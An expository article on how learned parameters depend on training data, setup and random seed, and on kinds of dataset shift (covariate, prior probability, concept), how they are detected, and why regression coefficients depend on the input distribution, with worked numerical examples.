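# How learned parameter values depend on training data and learning setup, and the problem of dataset shift

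## What a learned parameter is and what its value depends on

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The program, or model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function fits the examples. A straight line that predicts one school grade from another has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) as of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

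People often want to interpret these numbers as well as use them. An epidemiologist takes the slope of a fitted line as the strength of a link between smoking and disease. An engineer searches a neural network for the weights that make it recognise a face. But different data, settings or random choices during training could have produced different numbers.

### Training as a search

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with the output y that the model ought to give for it. For instance, x may be a photograph and y the name of the animal in it. The model is a function f(x; θ), where θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together. Each value of θ gives one particular rule for turning inputs into predictions, and the family of rules given by all possible values of θ is called the model class.

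A loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y) measures how far a prediction lies from the right output. For numerical outputs the usual choice is the squared difference. Over a dataset D of n pairs, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

and training is the search for a θ that makes it small. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, add a regularisation term to this sum. It favours some parameter values over others whatever the examples are, typically by adding a charge for large values.

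For a straight line under squared loss, algebra gives the best θ in one step. Neural networks, which stack layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them, have no such formula. Their parameters (mostly weights, the multipliers in those sums) start from some initial values and move in small steps:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the step. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, because using the whole dataset every time would take too much computation. The search ends when the training budget runs out or the loss stops falling. A neural network's θ is therefore the point where the search stopped, and a search from a different starting point may well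 stop elsewhere.

### Dataset, setup and seed

A compact way to write all this is

θ = A(D, s, r),

where A is the whole procedure, D the dataset, s the learning setup and r the random seed. One execution of A, with one choice of each, is a training run.

D covers which examples were used, how many there were, and their labels after cleaning and filtering. The learning setup s is everything else that determines the result: the model class, the loss, the method for choosing initial values and data order, the optimiser (the exact rule for taking steps), the hardware and software, and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, that the developer or an automatic search chooses and that gradient steps do not change.

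*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much s can contain. The larger of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In the main stage of training, the input is a stretch of text and the output is mainly the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. D is 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, from which the company filtered out batches of machine-generated pages. The setup s includes 61 layers, the optimiser Muon for most of the parameters and AdamW for the rest, a learning rate that peaks at 0.0002 and ends at a tenth of that, and batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. It also includes a procedure for sudden spikes in the loss, in which the system rolls training back a short way and continues for a while under a modified rule. Later stages of training change the weights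 again, each using its own data and settings.

The seed r is the starting number from which a computer calculates a sequence of "random" numbers, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) briefly describes several places where training uses this sequence. Initial weights commonly come from a bell curve around zero, whose width depends on the number of connections into the layer. The setup specifies this curve, and the seed determines which values are drawn from it. The order of the examples comes from a shuffle, either once or before every pass through the data. Many setups also alter each training example at random (data augmentation), for instance by flipping a picture.

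A single run may have several seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) uses separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, so that an experimenter can fix two and vary the third. Where the distinction does not matter, r stands for all the seeds.

D, s and r are not entirely separate. Developers usually choose hyperparameters by training with several settings on part of the dataset and checking the results on another part, and Bouthillier and colleagues include this step in their model of training. A different dataset may therefore affect θ both directly and by changing s. Chance can also affect which settings are tried and how the data is split, which adds another source of randomness to the result.

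A fixed seed does not always guarantee a repeatable run either. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the documentation of a widely used software library, says that results may differ between processor types even with identical seeds, and that exact matches are not guaranteed across releases of the library. One reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A graphics processor adds thousands of gradient contributions in parallel, often in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek wrote routines that force a fixed order, partly to make faults easier to trace. Without such routines, A is not strictly a function of D, s and r, because it also depends on a small unrecorded input.

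### Values, function and accuracy

Two trained models can differ in their parameter values, in the function they compute, and in their accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test examples a model gets right; for numerical outputs, average error is used instead. A conclusion about one of these three properties often does not hold for the others.

Take a model with two parameters, f(x; a, b) = b·a·x. It is a tiny neural network with one hidden unit, which computes a·x and passes the result on to be multiplied by b. With a = 2 and b = 3 the model computes 6x. With a = 1 and b = 6 it also computes 6x, and so it does with a = −2 and b = −3. For any g other than zero,

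(b/g)·(g·a)·x = b·a·x.

The values differ, but the function stays exactly the same, and so does its accuracy on any test set. The value of a alone does not determine whether the output rises or falls with x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the same identity for layers of any width, with matrices in place of a and b and an invertible matrix in place of g. A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a parameter symmetry.

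Two models can also have the same accuracy but compute different functions. Suppose two image classifiers each get 900 of the same 1,000 test pictures right. They may fail on the same 100 pictures and give identical answers on all 1,000, or they may fail on two sets of 100 with no overlap and so disagree on 200 pictures. Within one architecture, then, equal parameters give equal functions, and equal functions give equal accuracy on a given test set, but neither inference works in reverse.

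### Training and deployment distributions

Every dataset comes from some process, such as hospital admissions, a web crawl, or a camera on a particular road. The training distribution is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that this process generates, and D is a finite sample from it. A different sample from the same distribution would usually lead to a somewhat different θ. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs and outputs that occur when the model is in use.

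The standard theory assumes that the two distributions are equal. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, focuses on cases where this assumption fails, and calls a difference between the two distributions "dataset shift". In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey imagines a company that developed pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other makes, and a consultancy whose network intrusion detector was trained on four-year-old data. The question in each case is whether the change in data is a cause for concern.

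Developers usually check a trained model by setting aside a random part of the data, called the test set, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares a good score to a contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution. The test set and the training set come from the same process and share its peculiarities, so a high score cannot show whether the model relies on them.

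Suppose a utility wants to predict a town's electricity demand for cooling, in megawatts, from two thermometers on the same wall. Their readings, x₁ and x₂, are in degrees above 20, and the model is f(x; w₁, w₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every record the two readings are equal and demand is exactly 4 megawatts per degree, so any weights that add up to 4 fit the records perfectly.

Which pair comes out of training? Since x₁ equals x₂ in every record, the gradient for w₁ always equals the gradient for w₂. Each step moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never departs from its initial value. The data determine the sum, and the seed, through the initial weights, determines the difference. Here are two runs on the same data with the same setup:

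| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (w₁, w₂) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Final weights (w₁, w₂) | (2.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| Prediction when both thermometers read 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Prediction when the second reads 15 by mistake | 47.5 | 57.5 |

The last row shows what happens after someone cuts down the tree that shaded the second thermometer, and the afternoon sun raises its reading five degrees above the true temperature. True demand is still 40. Both models are now wrong, and the second model's error is more than twice the first's. The utility could not have foreseen these errors from any test set drawn from the old records, however large, because the two readings agree in all of those records and both models score perfectly on them.

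Changing s would also have changed the outcome. A regularisation term that penalises the squares of the weights pulls w₁ and w₂ towards each other, because for a given sum of the weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. That may be a sensible precaution, but the equality would come from the developer's choice of penalty, and the records would contain no evidence for it.

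*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that, in general, accuracy on the training distribution is not enough to identify the model that will do best on another distribution without further assumptions. In the thermometer case, the missing information could be a few records from after the tree came down, or the knowledge that thermometers in the sun read high.

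### A coefficient and a weight

Interpreting a parameter's value raises the question of whether the value would have been different with another sample from the same population, another population, another setup or another seed. The answer differs greatly between kinds of model, as two examples in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) show.

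An imaginary researcher, Laura, takes real records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and fits a line by least squares:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade for a student with an average Portuguese grade. The coefficient 0.77 is the difference in predicted maths grade between two students whose Portuguese grades are one point apart, and Laura interprets it as the strength of association between the two grades. The random seed doesn't affect these values, because squared loss has a single minimum as long as the Portuguese grades are not all the same, and any sound method will find it. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval, from 0.63 to 0.91, indicates how much the estimate would vary over repeated samples if the assumptions of the linear model hold.

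That interval does not account for the other things the slope depends on. Schools in another country might give a different slope. The same schools might too if Laura added parents' education as a second input, because the slope would then measure the gap between students whose parents had the same schooling. Still, only a few things could have changed the number, and a careful reader can check each one.

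Laura then fits a neural network with three layers to all the attributes in the records. One of its weights connects the second input to the third unit of the first layer. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a high value for this weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the rest of the network. The weight's position is also arbitrary, because swapping the third unit with the fourth, along with all their connections, puts a different number in that place without changing the function the network computes. Researchers disagree about whether such a weight can represent anything in the world.

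Laura can find out how much the weight varies by retraining her network with a hundred different seeds, which takes little compute. Doing this for one of the 1.6 trillion weights in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take far more, because each repetition of the main stage of training means another pass over 33 trillion tokens.

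## The ways training data and deployment data come to differ

Statisticians and economists knew that a sample can misrepresent its population long before machine learning researchers named the problem. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) gave economists a simple way to correct for this and used it to re-estimate a model of women's labour supply. Wages are recorded only for women who have jobs, and those women are not a random sample of all women. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) dealt with surveys and designed experiments whose inputs follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. Shimodaira called this covariate shift, "covariate" being a statistician's word for an input. At a Tokyo workshop, Shimodaira said the name was invented to make a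 title for the paper.

The term "dataset shift" came out of another workshop, held on 9 December 2006 at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS). Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues called it *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, and their announcement covered only covariate shift. A blog post by one attendee, *learning when test and train inputs* (2007), gives the example of an insurer that must decide whom to cover but has claims records only for people it has already covered. The four organisers later edited the 2009 collection, in which they widened the subject to dataset shift in general. Amos Storkey's opening chapter, which began as a workshop talk called *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), sorts such shifts into six kinds.

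### Storkey's six kinds

Any joint distribution of inputs and outputs splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

Most predictive models estimate P(y|x), the probability of an output given the input. P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the output. Any joint distribution of x and y can be factorised as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y). For each kind of shift, Storkey chooses a factorisation that follows how the data were generated, because a change in the world then tends to alter one factor and leave the others unchanged.

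In simple covariate shift, the joint distribution is factored as P(y|x)P(x), and only P(x) changes. Storkey's example is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but someone whose habits stay the same has the same risk as before (leaving passive smoking aside), so the right prediction for a given x does not change. Whether the fitted model should change depends on whether its model class contains the true relation between x and y.

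In prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia presumably looks the same on an X-ray in winter as in summer, so P(y) has risen but P(x|y) has not changed. Since the classifier still relies on the summer rate in doubtful cases, the true winter rate may be higher than 5%. Some studies create this shift by design. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data from a case-control study, with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, and then used on the general population.

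Sample selection bias arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the training set. Let v = 1 for a case that gets in and v = 0 for one that does not. The training distribution is then

P(x, y | v=1) = P(v=1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(v=1),

and the deployment distribution is plain P(x, y). (Storkey's version leaves out the denominator, without which the probabilities do not add up to one.) The factor that differs is P(v=1 | x, y), which operates in training and is absent in deployment. A street survey under-represents people who have trouble walking. A speed check at a fixed point on a motorway over-represents fast drivers, because more of them pass it in an hour. Regression to the mean is another case. Suppose officials pick the districts with the worst illness rates, introduce some measures and find that the rates fall. Part of the fall would have come anyway, since some of those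 districts were on the list through bad luck.

When classes are imbalanced, a developer may select training data on purpose to balance them. Loan defaults are rare, for example, so a developer may discard most of the repaid loans to get equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans. The chance of keeping a loan then depends only on its class, so the selection factor reduces to P(v=1 | y). Unlike the organiser of a street survey, the developer knows the value of this factor. The selection changes P(y) but not P(x|y), so it is a prior probability shift of known size.

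Domain shift is a change in how the inputs are measured or described. Suppose the output depends on an underlying quantity x₀ that nobody observes, and the data contain x = f(x₀) instead. Then

P(x, y) = Σ P(y|x₀) P(x₀), summed over every x₀ for which f(x₀) = x,

and the part that changes is f. Inflation does this to money. A salary of 30,000 in a record from 1995 bought more than the same figure buys now, even if the link between purchasing power and loan repayment is what it always was. Storkey also mentions a camera that moves from a well-lit place to a dark one.

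Finally, in source component shift the data come from several sources s, each with its own character:

P(x, y) = Σₛ P(x, y|s) P(s).

The proportions P(s) of the data's sources can change. Storkey thinks this may be the most common kind of dataset shift. Suppose a retailer wants to predict which phones will be returned with dead batteries. The failure rate is 2% for phones from factory A and 10% for phones from factory B, but the retailer's records do not show the factory. When A supplies 80% of the phones, 3.6% fail. If a new contract cuts A's share to 30%, 7.6% fail. P(y|x) has more than doubled, although neither factory's failure rate has changed. If the records had included the factory, a model could have learned the two rates separately, and the new contract would not have made its predictions worse. Storkey's category also includes data in which several sources influence every case to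 varying degrees, and data in which each observation is an average over a mixed population.

The boundaries between the six are not sharp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night as an example of covariate shift. In Storkey's scheme, this example fits better under domain shift, because the way a scene turns into pixels changes. Storkey also shows how to rewrite selection bias as source component shift, by treating cases with equal chances of rejection as one source, but finds this unnatural. Source component shift involves a change in the causes, whereas selection bias involves only a change in how the data are collected.

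### What selection does to the learned relation

For selection bias, a little algebra shows what a model will learn from the selected sample:

P(y | x, v=1) = P(y|x) × P(v=1 | x, y) / P(v=1 | x).

If selection depends on x alone, the fraction equals one and P(y|x) does not change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) distinguish four cases in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Selection that depends on neither x nor y causes no shift. Selection on x alone can cause covariate shift, and selection on y alone can cause prior probability shift. Selection on both can cause almost any kind of shift.

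Banks have long faced this problem because they find out who defaults only among the applicants they approved. A bank that approves loans by a fixed formula based only on the application form selects on x. Now suppose that 10% of the applicants who give a certain set of answers on the form would default, and that a loan officer interviews each of them. Based on an unrecorded impression, the officer approves 80% of those who would repay and 50% of those who would default. The default rate among approved applicants is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.72), or 6.5%. A model trained on the bank's loans will learn this rate, and will underestimate the 10% default rate at a lender that approves everyone who gives those answers.

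Heckman's correction handles such cases when the outcome and the selection both follow linear models with normally distributed errors. The outcome is y = β₁·x₁ + u₁, and a case enters the sample when β₂·x₂ + u₂ is above zero. With the standard deviation of u₂ set to one, the average outcome among selected cases is

E[y | selected] = β₁·x₁ + c λ(β₂·x₂), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, Φ is the area under it to the left of z, and c is the covariance of the two errors. λ is large for cases that were selected despite a low probability of selection, which must have had an unusually high u₂. The analyst first estimates β₂ from records of which cases were selected and which were not, then calculates λ for each selected case and adds it to the regression as an extra input, which removes the bias in β₁.

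This often works less well in practice than in theory. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that if the same inputs predict both selection and outcome, λ may nearly duplicate what the regression already contains, leaving the correction with little power. The bank would need a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as how busy the branch was that day. If the bank rejects every applicant of some type, it has no outcomes for that type.

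### Concept shift, and the muddle over names

Storkey's list has no separate entry for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs alone, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. Where x causes y, their definition requires P(y|x) to change while P(x) stays the same; where y causes x, it requires P(x|y) to change while P(y) stays the same. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, went wrong in this way when the relation between people's searches and the number of people ill changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate concept shift the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. They considered it impossible at the time to solve cases in which both distributions change at once.

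"A unifying view on dataset shift in classification" aims mainly to make the vocabulary consistent. It reports that dataset shift has appeared under names such as "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", and that one paper gives two conflicting definitions of covariate shift. It classifies covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift as kinds of shift, and selection bias and environments that vary over time or place as causes that can produce any of them. This scheme is easier to use than Storkey's list, which mixes kinds and causes.

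The confusion has continued since the paper was published, and the paper contributes to it. Its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps P(x|y) fixed, which is the standard meaning, but its conclusion keeps P(y|x) fixed instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses the second definition for label shift, another name for prior probability shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) keeps P(x) fixed. Neither of these variants describes a separate kind of shift. P(y) is the sum of P(y|x) P(x) over all inputs, so it can change only if one of those factors does. If P(y|x) is fixed, P(x) must have changed, which is covariate shift, and if P(x) is fixed, P(y|x) must have changed, which is concept shift. Readers therefore need to check a paper's formula to know what it means by "label shift".

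*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a new kind of shift, conditional probability shift, in which a disease's frequency changes differently across ages while the distribution of symptoms, given age and disease status, stays the same. An outbreak that mostly affects children could cause this.

### Why the causal direction matters

Smoking causes cancer, so when a model predicts cancer (y) from smoking (x), a change in smoking habits alters P(x) but not P(y|x). Pneumonia causes coughing, so when a model predicts pneumonia (y) from coughing (x), an epidemic alters P(y) and leaves P(x|y) alone. The chance that a cough means pneumonia may rise a great deal during the epidemic, although pneumonia makes people cough no more than before. Storkey bases the whole classification on this difference in causal direction. Lipton and colleagues, who credit the observation to Bernhard Schölkopf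 and co-authors, give the rule of thumb that covariate shift fits problems where effects are predicted from causes, and label shift fits those where causes are predicted from effects.

While conditions are stable, none of this makes any difference to a model of P(y|x). Both splits describe the same distribution, so a model that predicts diseases from symptoms can fit the data and pass every test on held-out records, even though causation runs the other way. Then P(y) changes. By Bayes' rule,

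P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x),

so P(y|x) changes too, and the model is out of date, as Storkey warns.

The causal direction between x and y suggests which shift to expect, but it can be hard to establish. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class credit card fraud as a case where x causes y, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally say that y causes x, since a thief's possession of the card leads to the strange purchases. The distribution that should stay the same may also change. For example, a new strain of pneumonia could look different on an X-ray, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

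### A worked example

In spam filtering, the label y causes the text x, because the sender decides to send an advertisement and then writes the words. Suppose a developer trains a filter on messages of which half are spam, then installs it where only 10% are spam, and that spam and legitimate mail each read the same in both places. What should happen to a message that the filter scores at 0.80?

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of spam divided by the probability of a legitimate message:

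P(spam|x)/P(legitimate|x) = [P(x|spam)/P(x|legitimate)] × [P(spam)/P(legitimate)].

The last factor is 1 in training and 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, in use. The factor before it stays the same. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, so the correct odds in use are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose that in a training set of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, 40 of the spam messages (8%) and 10 of the legitimate ones (2%) score 0.80. At the same rates, 1,000 messages in use, of which 100 are spam and 900 legitimate, would include 8 spam and 18 legitimate messages with that score. The probability that one of these 26 messages is spam is therefore 8/26, or about 0.31. By the same correction, a score of 0.90 should fall to 0.50, and a score of 0.99 to 0.92.

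If the filter is a logistic regression, only one of its parameters has to change. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum, in which the class frequencies appear only as a constant. The intercept b₀ therefore changes by ln(1/9) = −2.20, while the slopes b₁, b₂ and so on stay the same. With plenty of data, two developers who trained on the two mixtures would get about the same slope for the word "prize" but very different intercepts. This assumes that the regression is correctly specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. Otherwise the slopes can change too.

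According to Storkey, people who balance their training data often skip this correction, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier appears to do better. By skipping it, they decide, knowingly or not, how much each kind of error matters. A spam filter that deletes every message with an uncorrected score above 0.5 is deleting every message with more than a 10% chance of being spam. This is the best policy for someone who minds one missed spam message as much as nine lost legitimate ones. Few people would choose that ratio for their email, though it may be reasonable for emergency warnings.

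The calculation also needs the 10% figure. Estimating it from unlabelled messages is possible under some assumptions, which a later section covers.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A deployed model receives inputs, and the true outputs often come late or never. All that an observer can compare directly is the old P(x) with the new one. Suppose a clinic's past records show that 10% of patients had a certain infection, and that 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others had a cough. Altogether, then, 18% of patients coughed, and half of those were infected. This month 34% are coughing. At least three stories fit:

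| What happened | Share of patients infected | Chance that a coughing patient is infected |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak, with symptoms as before (prior probability shift) | 30% | 79% |
| A new rule refers more people with coughs to the clinic (covariate shift) | 18% | 50% |
| Wildfire smoke makes uninfected people cough (concept shift) | 10% | 26% |

The unlabelled records are identical in all three cases, so no statistical method can distinguish between the cases from those records alone. Doing so requires other information, perhaps from direct observation.

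Recording more inputs can help rule out a pure prior probability shift. If the clinic also recorded fever and blood counts, such a shift would require the distribution of these inputs among new patients to be a mixture of the distributions for the old infected and uninfected patients. A pattern that no such mixture could produce would rule out that explanation. Covariate shift is much harder to rule out, because it allows any change in P(x). Shai Ben-David, in the closing discussion of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls the assumption of covariate shift practically vacuous unless it comes with some restriction on how labels can depend on inputs. For example, all the training data might come from a region where every label is 1, and all the deployment data from a region where every label is 0. The training data would then be useless, even though P(y|x) had not changed.

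*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where training and deployment inputs do not overlap, because there is no training value of P(y|x) at the new inputs to compare against. It proposes a modified definition that can be estimated from samples.

Some methods can identify the kind of shift because they consider only a few kinds. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a system that sorts shifts in medical images into changes in disease prevalence, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. The distinction matters because a correction meant for changed prevalence may make a model's probabilities much less accurate when the real cause is a covariate shift, such as a new scanner. The system has no category for concept shift, so its results depend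 on the assumption that none has occurred.

### What shift detectors can and cannot show

The simplest detectors run a statistical test of whether a batch of new inputs could have come from the same distribution as a reference batch. Their sensitivity depends heavily on batch size. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tried the tests in two software packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on image classifiers that moved from one collection of aerial pictures to another. Detection rates generally rose with the number of pictures per batch. The Cramér–von Mises test did well even with the smallest batches, while other methods needed many more pictures. Failure to detect a shift in a small batch is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

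Tests for shift tend to be weak on raw images or other inputs with thousands of dimensions, so Lipton and colleagues propose testing the classifier's predictions instead. They prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if P(y) changes, provided that every class in deployment also appeared in training and that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class) is invertible. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the test did almost as well as one that used the true labels. Without the assumption of label shift, a change in the predictions could also come from another kind of shift, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the rise in coughs.

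Many real shifts are harmless. If a hospital starts admitting more patients of a type that the model handles well, the input distribution changes, but accuracy may improve. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises ordinary shift tests for raising alarms in such cases. Its method, D3M, instead tracks disagreement between models, and provably detects a loss of performance under certain assumptions about the shift.

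Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, apply a similar idea to prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained on millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. Their monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on a small labelled set of familiar cases while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict less when the new batch differs from the familiar cases, so the loss on the labelled set falls lower than it would for a familiar batch. The monitor raises an alarm when this loss is lower than in nearly all of K trial runs on familiar data. If the inputs have not shifted, the probability of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K+1), where α is an alarm level fixed in advance. This bound is 6% for α = 5% and K = 99.

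Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones. Its mathematical guarantee of detecting a shift is much weaker than its guarantee against false alarms. The detection guarantee covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it, so only experiments support the method for moderate shifts.

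No monitor of this type can detect a concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged, because the monitor's output then has the same distribution as before the shift. The limit on false alarms therefore still applies. With the settings above, Nguyen and colleagues' monitor would have at most a 6% chance of raising an alarm, however far accuracy had fallen.

Detecting that sort of change requires true outputs, though perhaps not many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true labels with a larger number of synthetic ones from a second model. The method calculates a lower bound on the deployed model's average loss so far and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original loss by more than a set tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds for any finite sample and needs no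 assumption about the kind of shift, but someone has to keep supplying true labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and co-authors that adapts to mild covariate shifts and diagnoses harmful shifts as either concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts.

Storkey had already argued in the 2009 book that only the most foolhardy practitioner would rely on a model in new conditions without checking some of its predictions there, and that even a few true outputs from the new setting provide a lot of information about what has shifted. In the clinic, testing twenty or thirty coughing patients for the infection would probably be enough to tell an outbreak from wildfire smoke.

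## Why fitted coefficients depend on where the inputs lie

Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so with enough data, models fitted before and after the shift have the same parameters if the model class contains the true relation between inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the parameters usually differ, however much data there is. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, because its coefficients have an exact formula.

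### A line fitted to a curve

Let X be the column of inputs, with a 1 placed on top so that one coefficient serves as the intercept, and let β be the column of coefficients. The prediction is β'X, which is each input times its coefficient, added up. With unlimited data, least squares gives the β that minimises E[(Y − β'X)²], where E is the average over the joint distribution P of inputs and output. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so E[X(Y − β'X)] = 0, and therefore

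β(P) = E[XX']⁻¹ E[XY].

In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) write β(P) instead of β because the coefficients depend on the whole joint distribution P. E[XX'] consists of averages of the inputs and their products, so it changes when the inputs do. Its inverse exists unless one input is an exact linear combination of the others, as with the two thermometers that always agreed.

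With a single input x, the formula reduces to

slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x), intercept = E[y] − slope × E[x].

Suppose the true law is y = x² and an analyst fits a straight line. The result depends on the range from which the inputs come:

| Inputs uniform on | E[x] | E[y] | Cov(x, y) | Var(x) | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 | −1/6 |
| 1 to 2 | 3/2 | 7/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3 | −13/6 |
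| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The law is the same in every row. Adding noise that averages zero at every x would not change the coefficients, because E[XY] depends on the outputs only through their average at each input. On the range from −1 to 1, the fitted slope is zero even though x determines y completely, because the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right.

The line fitted between 0 and 1 is a decent approximation there, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. Between 1 and 2 its error is 1.34, about 240 times as large. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4.

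Buja and colleagues state the general rule that, among joint distributions with the same average output at each input, the least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of the inputs. If the average is linear, with E[Y|X] = β₀'X, then E[XY] = E[XX']β₀, so the formula gives β(P) = β₀ wherever the inputs lie. For the other direction, take one input and three points on the true curve that are not in a straight line. The fitted line passes through the first two points if all the inputs lie there, but through the first and third if all the inputs lie at those points, so the coefficients differ.

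This conflicts with a habit of textbook statistics, which treats the inputs as fixed numbers and ignores their distribution. The usual justification is that the joint density is p(y|x; θ) p(x), so p(x) cancels in the likelihood ratio of any two values of θ and seems to have no bearing on θ. Buja and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds only if some value of θ gives the true p(y|x). If none does, the best-fitting θ depends partly on p(x).

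The same effect makes coefficients vary between samples from a single population, even without noise. For example, a line fitted to the points on y = x² at x = 0 and x = 1/2 has a slope of 1/2, but a line fitted to the points at x = 1/2 and x = 1 has a slope of 3/2. The usual standard errors leave out this variation, and the next section covers the "sandwich" formula that includes it.

### Well-specified coefficients

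A model is misspecified if its class does not contain the true relation. For the textbook linear model, the true relation would have to include normally distributed noise of constant size, which is more than anyone needs in order to make sense of a slope. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, therefore define the idea for one fitted quantity at a time. A quantity θ is well-specified for a given P(y|x) if

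θ(P(y|x), P(x)) = θ(P(y|x), P′(x))

for every pair of input distributions P(x) and P′(x) for which θ can be calculated. In words, a well-specified quantity does not move when the inputs do.

By this definition, a least-squares slope is well-specified whenever the average output is linear in the inputs, even if the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. The average size of the noise is well-specified only if the noise is equally large for all inputs. A line fitted by least absolute deviations follows the median instead of the mean, so its slope is well-specified if the median output is linear in the inputs. For example, if average income rises in a straight line with age but median income follows a curve, the least-squares slope is well-specified but the least-absolute-deviations slope is not.

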